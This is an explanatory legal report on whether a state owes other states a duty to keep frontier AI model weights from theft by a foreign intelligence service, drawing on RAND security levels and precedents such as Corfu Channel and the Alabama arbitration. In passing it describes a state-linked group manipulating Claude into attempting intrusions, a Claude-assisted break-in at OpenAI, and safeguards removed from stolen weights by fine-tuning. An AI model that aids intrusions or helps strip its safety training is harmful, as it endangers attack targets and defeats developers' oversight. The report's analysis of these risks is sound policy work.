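# State responsibility when a foreign intelligence service steals AI model weights from a domestic firm

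## What would be stolen, and why might the robbed state have to answer for it?

State responsibility is the part of international law that covers when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it then owes them. Most of its rules grew out of disputes over things like seized property, mistreated foreigners and armed bands crossing a border. This report considers a newer kind of case, in which a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, from a private company, and the copy later harms a third country. The state that stole the model is the obvious culprit, but it is much less clear whether the country where the company operates, itself a victim of the theft, can also owe something to the harmed country.

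No court has decided such a case. Lawyers would start from the Articles on State Responsibility, completed with a commentary in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments cite many of them as customary law, which binds all states.

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A (the home state) trains a frontier model. The intelligence service of State B (the thief state) breaks into the company's network and copies the model. Some months later, State B uses it in a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in State C (the injured state). In a variant, a criminal gang with no government backing steals the model instead.

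A foreign cyberattack is easy to imagine. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks, to get into several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The theft of model weights needs more explanation.

### What the thief would carry off

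An AI model of this kind is a large network of simple connected units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the others. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network gives useful outputs, so the finished weights hold nearly everything the company paid for. They are also compact, which makes them easier to steal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes them as effectively a single computer file and treats access to that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a laboratory's know-how, by contrast, is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

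In a report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, a thief who already held the weights would need only the model's architecture, which is the plan of the network before training starts, and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those prices are two years old and today's models are bigger, but an intelligence service with access to a data centre would have little trouble meeting the running costs.

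The size of frontier weights helps the defender a little. They take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than an engineer leaving with the architecture in her memory. Partly for this reason, RAND considered weights easier to protect than most of what an AI company owns.

A stolen copy of a model would be more dangerous than the original because the developer could not control how it was used. A company that sells access to a model keeps it on its own servers, where it can filter requests, close accounts and look for abuse. In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had manipulated Claude into attempting to infiltrate about thirty targets around the world. Anthropic could see this only because the attackers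 were using its service, not a stolen copy on their own machines.

Other safeguards are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so they are copied when the weights are stolen, but a thief can soon remove them. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how users can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the unwanted behaviour. A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. According to the report, this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A company that expects to keep its model on its own servers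 has less reason to accept that risk.

The theft also can't be undone. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not even notice, and B has no missing object to return. When weights circulate publicly, hosting sites can delete the copies they hold, though Bengio and colleagues note that determined users will find others. Hosting sites can't delete a copy held inside an intelligence service. The company can fix flaws in its own version and release better models, and the stolen one will eventually become dated, but B can keep using it for as long as it likes.

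### Distillation is something else

Much of the public argument about Chinese firms "stealing" American AI concerns distillation rather than the theft of model weights. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that this is an established technique with many legitimate uses. US officials object to developers using it on a competitor's model secretly and against the competitor's terms.

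In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, made that accusation formally. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on large-scale distillation by firms based in China, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these firms drew billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, from at least late 2024, and got around regional blocks through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". When the White House made a similar accusation earlier in 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

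Even if the advisory is entirely accurate, none of the conduct it describes is a theft of weights. A distiller queries the model as a customer and collects its answers. It still has to train its own model, which will resemble the original only in the areas its questions covered. Meanwhile, the victim can block accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its replies to suspected distillers. Someone who copies the weights has the complete model immediately. The rest of this report concerns the theft of weights, and the distillation campaigns are poor evidence of how often that happens.

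### Has it happened, and could it?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to have added one. However, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The examples were a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both were apparently leaked by people who already had access, with no foreign service involved.

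The clean record is only weak reassurance, since a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace and a robbed company might not disclose the theft. Intruders have got into AI companies before. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, notes that a hacker reportedly reached OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Their intrusion was benign, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, described it as part of a bug-hunting programme. But a state with thousands of specialists has reason to try if a team that small could succeed.

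RAND's scale offers a more systematic way to judge the danger. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, among them government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, RAND sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources and estimated which methods of attack would work for each. Its five security levels correspond to these categories. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 2 adds professionals looking for an easy target, and level 3 adds cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state services. Level 5 is meant to withstand those services' top-priority operations, though *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for reaching it, claims only that a system at this level "could plausibly thwart" them. The levels mark points on a continuum, so a company "at level 3" may be strong in one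 respect and weak in another.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The fullest retelling, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead puts both companies below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

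Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised these assessments, saying that RAND had made them without seeing its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the method, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its own risk report in August. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that state attackers using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that every other frontier developer also fell short of the necessary standard. This admission is better evidence than an outsider's score because Anthropic had the most to lose by making it. In the example, B's theft is therefore a realistic prospect, and A could hardly claim that nobody had warned it.

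### Whose act, which duty, what debt

Suppose this happens and C's hospitals go offline. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, C's lawyers would have to establish, in order, whose conduct they are complaining about (attribution), whether that conduct broke an obligation owed to C (breach) and, if so, what the responsible state has to do to make up for it (reparation).

Attribution means treating what a person or body did as the conduct of a state. Under the basic rule, a state answers for its organs, and an intelligence service is an organ of the state that runs it, even when its officers exceed their orders. So the break-in is B's act, and the fact that it took place on A's soil does not make it A's. It would be A's act only if A's own officials had taken part, or if A had directed the thieves or afterwards adopted the theft as its own, and none of this happens in the example.

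The company's carelessness is not A's act either. A private firm does not act for the state merely because it operates, pays tax or holds a licence there. Its carelessness could count as A's act if A had given the company governmental power or was directing the conduct in question. A state's knowledge of private conduct is not enough to make that conduct its own. For the same reason, the American agencies' phrase about distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", would not by itself make those campaigns China's own conduct.

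| Step in the example | Who does it | Whose conduct in law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights lie behind weak security | The company | No state's |
| Nobody sets or enforces security rules, or passes on a warning | A's legislature, regulators and agencies | A's |
| The break-in and the copying | B's intelligence service | B's |
| The same break-in, in the variant | A criminal gang | No state's, unless a state directs or controls the gang |
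| The attack on the hospitals | B's services | B's |

Only one row of the table belongs to A, and it consists of things A failed to do. International law does recognise wrongs of this kind: under the Articles a state can break an obligation by an omission as well as by an action. But an omission is wrongful only if there was a duty to act. The duty C would invoke is one of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm that it does not itself commit, and whether any such duty extends to the guarding of AI weights is a contested matter. (So is the question whether B's spying was unlawful in itself, apart from the attack that followed.)

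A responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, through restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation or satisfaction, such as an apology. Restitution is little use when the stolen thing is a copy and the harm is a closed hospital, so C would mostly be asking for money. To get it, C would have to show that A's omission *caused* the closure, even though B chose to steal the model and then to attack with it. C could therefore prove a breach by A and still recover nothing from A for the hospitals.

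C might still pursue a claim against A, because B will probably deny everything and the evidence against B may be secret or thin. A's failings would be easier to document, and only a government could have provided some of the missing protection. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and may not have the resources to protect themselves adequately. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have started to hire people with some of that expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more about security and should be required to. If A had the power to impose such a requirement, had read the reviews and did nothing, C would base its case in court on that inaction.

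## Does a state owe other states a duty to keep AI weights from being stolen?

State A's failure to protect the weights breaks international law only if A owed State C a duty to protect them. No treaty appears to deal with stolen model weights, so C would have to persuade a court that an existing duty, developed in disputes over warships, factory smoke or embassies, also covers a file on a private company's servers.

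Any such duty would be one of due diligence, an obligation of conduct that would require the state to make a proper effort to prevent the harm, but not to succeed. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current project on due diligence, quotes a common formula for that effort in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), a talk to European governments' legal advisers. A state must "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

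That formula describes how hard a state must try, but lawyers disagree about when it has to try at all. Some treat due diligence as a duty in itself, which applies whenever one state's territory is a source of danger to another. Others treat it only as a measure of how well a state has performed some other duty, so C would first have to identify that other duty.

### Letting territory be used against others

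The usual starting point is the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships. The Court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Max Huber had already reasoned in the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928 that a state's exclusive authority over its territory obliges it to protect other states' rights there, since those states may not police the territory themselves.

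According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, the Court suggested two conditions. The state must know of the potential harm to another state's rights, and there must be a real possibility that it could prevent or reduce that harm through reasonable action.

This rule requires a single act that both uses A's territory and infringes C's rights, so it fits the theft of the weights badly. The copying takes place on A's territory, but its victims are A and the company. C has no right in the weights and has lost nothing yet. When B attacks the hospitals months later, it clearly violates C's rights, but it uses its own machines and its own copy of the weights, without using A's territory.

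There would be such an act if B rented servers in A and ran the stolen model on them, or routed the attack through A's networks. The rule would then apply, and A would have to act once it knew. But A would owe the same duty if B had trained the model itself, because the duty would concern the misuse of A's servers and would not depend on how well anyone had guarded the weights.

C's best argument for extending the rule comes from the *Alabama* arbitration. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The ship left Britain in 1862, took on its guns elsewhere and spent almost two years destroying Union merchant ships, mostly far from British waters. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence to stop it from leaving, and they awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate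 ships. C could argue that A is similarly responsible for harm the weights do after leaving its territory for good, because A was the last state with lawful authority over something dangerous and let it get out.

The rule's purpose also helps C somewhat. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), the proposal for the Commission's project, traces the duty to the idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that damage the rights *and interests* of others. C had an interest in the security of those weights before anyone attacked it, even if it had no right to them.

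A has good grounds for distinguishing its case from the *Alabama* arbitration. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain had agreed to the rules by which the arbitrators would judge it, including due diligence, and those rules concerned a neutral country's duties in wartime. The American minister in London had also warned the British government about that particular ship while it was still in a British yard, where officials could have detained it. The people who sailed the ship away were the yard's customers, whereas B stole the weights.

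A could also object that the stretched rule has no obvious limit. Thieves steal rifles, explosives, laboratory samples and hacking tools, and sometimes use them abroad. If the last state with authority over a dangerous object had to answer to everyone a thief later harmed with it, governments would have accepted an enormous liability without discussing it. C could reply that only exceptionally dangerous things should count, but it would then need a source for that threshold, and *Corfu Channel* doesn't provide one. For now A has the stronger argument, because the rule's wording emphasizes knowledge and the use of territory, although C can appeal to the rule's purpose.

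### Whether the rule binds states online

Governments don't even agree that the ordinary version of the rule is binding in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments adopted a norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use information and communications technologies on their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts. The experts presented the norm as voluntary and chose the word "should".

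A second group of experts explained the norm in 2021. According to UNIDIR, they took "knowingly" to mean that the state is aware, or that someone has notified it in good faith, that a wrongful act is being carried out from or through its territory. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act. The experts did not expect governments to monitor all activity on their networks.

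Even if the norm were binding law, it would barely help C's claim. It concerns attacks launched from a state's territory, whereas C complains that A failed to keep an intruder out. A would have known from the security reviews that rated American laboratories at or below level 3 that a theft was possible, but not that one was under way. B's intrusion may itself have been a wrongful act carried out through A's networks, but if so, it wronged A rather than C.

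Several governments, including the Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan, nevertheless regard due diligence as binding online. The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right, and that breaching it may be an internationally wrongful act. Japan said in 2021 that the duty could give a victim grounds to hold the territorial state responsible when the victim couldn't attribute an attack to any state. C may well be in that position if B denies everything.

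The United States takes the opposite view. It said in 2021 that it had not identified state practice, or evidence that states felt legally bound, to support a general obligation of due diligence. Britain argued the same year that since states had called the 2015 norm non-binding, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. Israel is also sceptical, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced.

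Much of this disagreement is about method. The Dutch start from a general rule of customary law, which covers new technology unless states make an exception, whereas the British ask whether states have accepted the rule for this technology in particular. *Corfu Channel* supports the Dutch approach, since the Court stated the duty in general terms and did not confine it to mines or straits. The sceptics can point out that governments deliberately chose not to call the rule binding in 2015.

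For a theft of weights, it matters more which states are sceptical of the duty than how many are. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the most likely home states include the United States and the United Kingdom, which have both declined to recognise the duty. If a customary rule did form, a state that had objected clearly and consistently while it was forming could claim exemption as a "persistent objector". The United States has begun to build the record of objections it would need for that claim.

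UN negotiations have not settled whether states owe this duty. A working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) describes last-minute edits to the report that reflected deep divisions. The working group's report seems to leave due diligence out of its discussion of international law. Such an omission is weak evidence for or against the duty, because a few delegations can keep a subject out of a consensus text.

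The discussion has since moved to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive meeting in July 2026 and spent part of a day on international law. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) records that delegations there said AI speeds up cyberattacks and makes them easier for attackers with fewer resources. They also complained that states use proxies to plausibly deny involvement. These are two of the reasons C would want a claim against A, but a government can share these concerns without accepting that states owe each other a duty to prevent the theft of AI weights.

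### Harm that crosses a border

C might have a stronger argument under the law on pollution, where the duty to prevent harm is much firmer. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the American state of Washington. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the damage even though the smelter, like the weights, belonged to a private company.

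The International Law Commission built on such cases in its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility of the same year. Under Article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. The Commission included both a small chance of disaster and a high chance of lesser harm. It also expected states to require prior authorisation for hazardous activities and to warn neighbours that might be harmed. A government could borrow much of this to license frontier AI training.

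However, the articles cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit partly to exclude the cross-border effects of economic policy. According to the Commission's commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. C therefore could not rely only on the physical harm it suffered, such as the stopped machines and the possible deaths of patients.

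The commentary gives an example close to the case of the weights. The articles cover the physical risk that a state's weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because that use is not a consequence of the stockpiling. A data centre that holds model weights also has physical effects on its surroundings, such as heat and a heavy demand for electricity, but the hospitals closed because B decided to attack them, not because of those effects.

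The International Court of Justice went further in some respects in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. It confirmed that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and it described due diligence as the standard for judging whether they have met that duty. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but lawyers give them great weight.

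According to Ridings, the Court thought that standard requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them vigilantly. The state must take account of scientific and technological information and of international standards, and what is reasonable depends partly on its capabilities. What the standard requires can change over time, though a court must assess it objectively. The Court also called the standard "stringent" but did not explain how a stringent standard differs from an ordinary one.

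C would be most interested in the Court's statement that a state can be responsible for failing to pass the rules needed to limit private firms' emissions, even though the emissions themselves are not the state's acts. C's complaint against A is almost exactly the same, with insecure storage of weights in place of emissions.

The substitution is hard to justify, though. The Court derived the duty to regulate from a duty to protect the environment, but the attack on C's hospitals harmed people and computer systems. If B had instead used the model to sabotage a chemical plant and poison a river, C would have suffered environmental damage, but it would still have to explain why A's duty to control pollution from its own territory extends to a poisoning planned and carried out by B.

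### Protecting lives in another country

Under human rights law, C could easily show that this kind of harm is covered, because the right to life protects hospital patients. Governments must not kill arbitrarily, and they must also take reasonable steps against threats to life from private people and companies. A government can violate the right by neglecting a known danger.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this to AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Experts cannot say how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that, together with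 the right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI development to reduce that risk.

If they are right, C could go a little further and argue that a state that must regulate dangerous models must also make sure developers protect them, because a regulator can't control how a model is used once a thief has a copy.

The argument has weak points even before that step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and many governments would deny that it is a binding general principle. Their concern is also extinction, a far greater harm than a temporary hospital shutdown. The principle is most useful where evidence of danger is missing, but in the example the security reviews and Anthropic's own admission provide fairly good evidence. C could instead argue that A ignored a known danger to life.

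The greater obstacle is that the patients are in C. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes its duties to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this broadly. In its view, states must take measures to ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad, where the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable. A theft by B may be foreseeable, but its effect on C's patients is much harder to call direct, since B has to steal the model, choose a target and carry out the attack. The United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory.

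Regional courts disagree about when a state owes duties to people in other countries. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may owe such duties when it has effective control over the activity that causes them environmental harm. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in a similar way when young people in Portugal sued more than thirty governments over climate change. C would prefer the Inter-American approach, but the United States has never accepted that court's jurisdiction, and a claim against Britain or France would go to the European Court.

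There is also some doubt about what the newer decisions establish. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, observed in July 2026 that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), he left open whether this is the regulating state's own due diligence duty or could instead fall under the rules on aiding another's wrong. C would prefer the first reading, because nothing in the example suggests that A helped B.

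### A duty in itself, or a measure of other duties?

C could find a duty much more easily if due diligence were an obligation in its own right. The International Law Commission has begun to examine whether it is. The Commission took up the topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, March 2026) is mainly a survey. According to the Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), the report reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later study.

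Ridings sees support for both views. The *Corfu Channel* formula looks like a duty in itself, and governments have revived it as one in their statements on cyberspace. But in the second half of the twentieth century, courts came to use due diligence as a standard attached to particular duties, such as those to prevent genocide or pollution, and by the early 2000s most scholars seemed to prefer that approach. The climate opinion can be read either way. In a notice for a lecture on it, Ridings asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had confined due diligence to being a standard.

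On the narrower reading, C's case is very weak, as the Court's *Tehran Hostages* judgment of 1980 illustrates. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from the people who overran it, but it already had specific duties to protect diplomats and their premises. States have not written a comparable duty to protect AI companies from theft for the benefit of third countries. Without a specific duty to which the standard could apply, the question of whether A had tried hard enough would not arise.

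A standalone duty of due diligence would get C past that point, but would not be enough to win the case. Ridings asks which rights of other states would trigger such a duty, and C would have to name one that was at stake when the thieves took the weights. The Commission dropped any general requirement of fault from the Articles on State Responsibility, leaving each particular duty to determine whether intention or negligence matters. Ridings asks whether a broad obligation of due diligence would bring fault back "through the back door", a concern A's lawyers would share.

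The Commission debated the report between 30 June and 6 July 2026 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on the legal character of due diligence, and he pressed for clearer distinctions. He suggested that one workable scheme would treat the rule against allowing harmful activities as the general rule, the duty of prevention as its application to the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. C would welcome a general rule that was not tied to pollution, but it would still have to show that a company's poor security is a "harmful activity" under that rule.

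He also raised the question of whether due diligence is essentially about territory and relations between neighbours, or about how states should behave internationally, wherever the harm begins. This question bears more directly on stolen weights, and he thought the first report had barely addressed it. He noted that a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a private body of leading international lawyers, had linked due diligence to sovereignty without mentioning territory or borders. If the Commission took the same approach, C would no longer have to show that B had used A's territory for the attack, which is the weakest part of its case under *Corfu Channel*.

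C is unlikely to get an answer soon. The project was still at its survey stage when governments discussed the Commission's annual reports in the General Assembly's legal committee in late October 2026, and the Commission took more than four decades to complete the Articles on State Responsibility. Oyarzábal warned against using environmental law as a template for all other fields, and recalled that an International Law Association study group had abandoned the same subject because it couldn't find a method that worked across fields.

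### A duty that states would have to write

Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by agreeing on the duty in a treaty. The nearest existing text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, which Druzin and colleagues call the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its parties must promote the reliability of AI systems through measures that "could include" security requirements. But those requirements are optional, the treaty is about human rights and democracy, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It is therefore hard to read the convention as a promise to C that A will protect model weights from foreign spies.

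A treaty containing such a promise would have to identify the models it covered, probably by their capabilities, and say what protection each government must require. It could set a level on a scale like RAND's or refer to a technical standard that experts keep up to date. It should also state that the parties owe the duty to one another even when the thief is a foreign state, because the existing rules are least certain in that case. Negotiators could start from existing drafts of international AI agreements.

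Only parties to a treaty on weights could rely on it, so C would have to join before the theft. Campaigning for a treaty could also weaken C's claim that a duty already exists. Britain treated the voluntary wording of the 2015 cyber norm as a sign that no binding rule yet existed, and A could treat C's campaign the same way. Negotiators often deal with this risk by adding a clause that preserves states' existing duties, and C would be wise to insist on one.

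## Does due diligence cover the acts of another state?

Even if C persuades a court that A owed it a duty of due diligence, A can object that such a duty covers only people A can govern. Iran could have sent police to the American embassy, and Canada's courts and regulators could have restrained the smelter's owners. A has much less power over a foreign intelligence service. B's officers may carry out the entire theft without leaving B, B will not extradite them, and A's courts would normally have to treat B itself as immune.

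C replies that A's power over the company is enough, even if A has no power over the thief. The company is on A's territory and subject to A's laws, so A can warn it or order it to improve its security. Courts and arbitrators have several times decided what a government owed when another state, or someone who may have been acting for one, operated on its territory. None of those disputes involved anything like model weights, and the outcomes depended heavily on what the government had known and could have done.

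### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice decided whether Albania was responsible for mine explosions that hit two British destroyers in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. According to the judgment, the British navy had swept the channel for mines in October 1944, checked it again early in 1945 and regarded it as safe. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired on two British cruisers there, and the two governments argued over the summer about whether foreign warships needed Albania's permission to pass. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to test Albania's attitude. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel.

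Britain told the Court that 44 men had died and 42 had been hurt. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo* gives the same numbers, though IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* lists 45 dead.

Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer called Karel Kovacic, said he had seen men loading mines onto two minesweepers in the port of Sibenik, and that the ships had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik and still found the case unproven. It held that so grave a charge against a state needed more certainty, and noted that Britain had not even established that Yugoslavia owned mines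 of that type. The Court concluded that the minelayers remained unknown. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge disagreed with the majority about Albania's responsibility but agreed that nobody had discovered who laid the mines.

The International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility treats the mines as the work of a third state, and a later passage names Yugoslavia as the apparent culprit. This may be accurate, but the Court made no such finding. It held Albania responsible regardless of who laid the mines. If the Court had found that a third state laid them, C could cite the judgment as a direct precedent for holding one state responsible for failing to deal with another state's covert operation.

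That is still quite useful to C. The minefield had two carefully planned rows, and the Court's experts thought they served both an offensive and a defensive purpose, so private smugglers were never a serious possibility. The judges gave no hint that Albania would have owed Britain less if a government had laid the mines.

### How the Court decided that Albania knew

The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines, or ought to have known, merely because they were in its waters. But because a foreign victim can rarely get direct proof of what happened inside another state's territory, it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". The same judgment held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel in November without permission, so Britain could not lawfully have investigated there on its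 own.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had plenty of circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines. Albania was watching the strait closely and had fired on passing ships. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers would have been in the area for at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested the lookout post at St George's Monastery with a small motor ship that showed no lights. They could hear it from 1,800 metres away and see it clearly as it came closer. Albania's later protests also counted against it, because it objected strongly to the British minesweepers but never to the mines, even though laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty.

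C could use this reasoning against a secretive government. If A's agencies were monitoring the company's network at the time of the theft, or if A found out about the break-in and said nothing to B, a court might infer that A knew more than it admitted. The inference would be weaker than in Albania's case, because governments often keep quiet about foreign spying to protect their sources. C could also demand an explanation before suing. The Court said that a state may have to account for an unlawful act on its territory and cannot avoid doing so by replying that it knows nothing.

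Once the judges had found that Albania knew about the mines, they had little left to decide, because Albania's own counsel had accepted that it would be responsible if it had known in time to warn shipping. Even if the minelayers had finished only the night before, Albania had time to warn the British ships. Its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned them. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Azevedo mentions an argument, raised briefly during the hearings, that only the minelayer has to announce its mines, not a third party who learns of them. A would like to make a similar argument about B, but the majority's decision rules it out.

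In a second judgment that December, also published as *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court set the compensation at £843,947, the full amount Britain had claimed. Of this, £700,087 was for the *Saumarez*, a total loss, and £93,812 was for damage to the *Volage*. The remaining £50,048 covered Britain's spending on pensions, medical treatment and similar costs for the dead and injured. Two Dutch naval experts had put the loss of the *Saumarez* somewhat higher, but the Court could not award more than Britain had asked for. Albania denied that the Court had the power to fix a sum, stayed away from the hearing, and did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

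The case most resembles the theft of weights in its overall pattern. Somebody carried out a secret operation on a state's territory, the victim suspected a government but couldn't prove it, and the territorial state had to answer for the whole loss. The big difference is what that state knew. Albania knew that there were mines in a particular channel and that ships were heading for them, whereas A knew from the security reviews only that a capable service could probably steal from its AI companies.

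A's agencies might learn more than that, by catching B inside the company's network or discovering a few weeks later that a copy had been taken. The case would then look much more like *Corfu Channel*, and C could argue that A had to warn other states, which it could easily do. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which don't depend on where the danger is, and not only on the rule about the use of territory. However, while a warning would have saved the *Saumarez*, C would learn only that B now had a powerful model, not when or where B would use it.

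### Warships from private yards

In the *Alabama* arbitration, the foreign power was known from the start. Confederate agents ordered ships from private British yards and disguised their purpose. According to *The Alabama Arbitration*, a history of the dispute, they passed off the future *Florida*, built at Liverpool in 1861 and 1862, as a ship for the Italian government, but the Italian consul said he had never heard of it. In February 1862, the American minister, Charles Francis Adams, told the British foreign secretary that the ship was for the Confederates.

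Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a party to the war but never as a state, so the dispute is not quite about one state operating on another's territory. It comes close, though, because the United States argued in its case at Geneva, published by the U.S. Department of State, that the Confederates had moved part of their government to Britain and were running it from there.

The arbitrators also rejected a defence based on the *Alabama*'s status as a Confederate warship. The Confederacy commissioned the ship after it had left Britain, and foreign warships usually enjoy immunity in port. According to the text in DIPublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, the arbitrators held that the later commission could not undo the breach of neutrality involved in building and arming the ship, and that immunity did not excuse Britain for letting it into colonial ports afterwards. A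 would therefore be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the matter became B's sovereign business as soon as B had the weights.

The arbitrators examined the Confederate cruisers one at a time and required Britain to pay for the damage done by only some of them. They reached these conclusions about the main ones:

| Ship | Finding about Britain | Liable? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Took no effective steps despite American warnings, then ordered its detention too late | Yes | 5–0 |
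| *Florida* | Took no adequate steps despite warnings; colonial officials were also negligent | Yes | 4–1 |
| *Shenandoah*, before it reached Melbourne | No lack of diligence when it left London as a merchant ship | No | 5–0 |
| *Shenandoah*, after Melbourne | Negligent officials let it secretly recruit men in the port | Yes | 3–2 |
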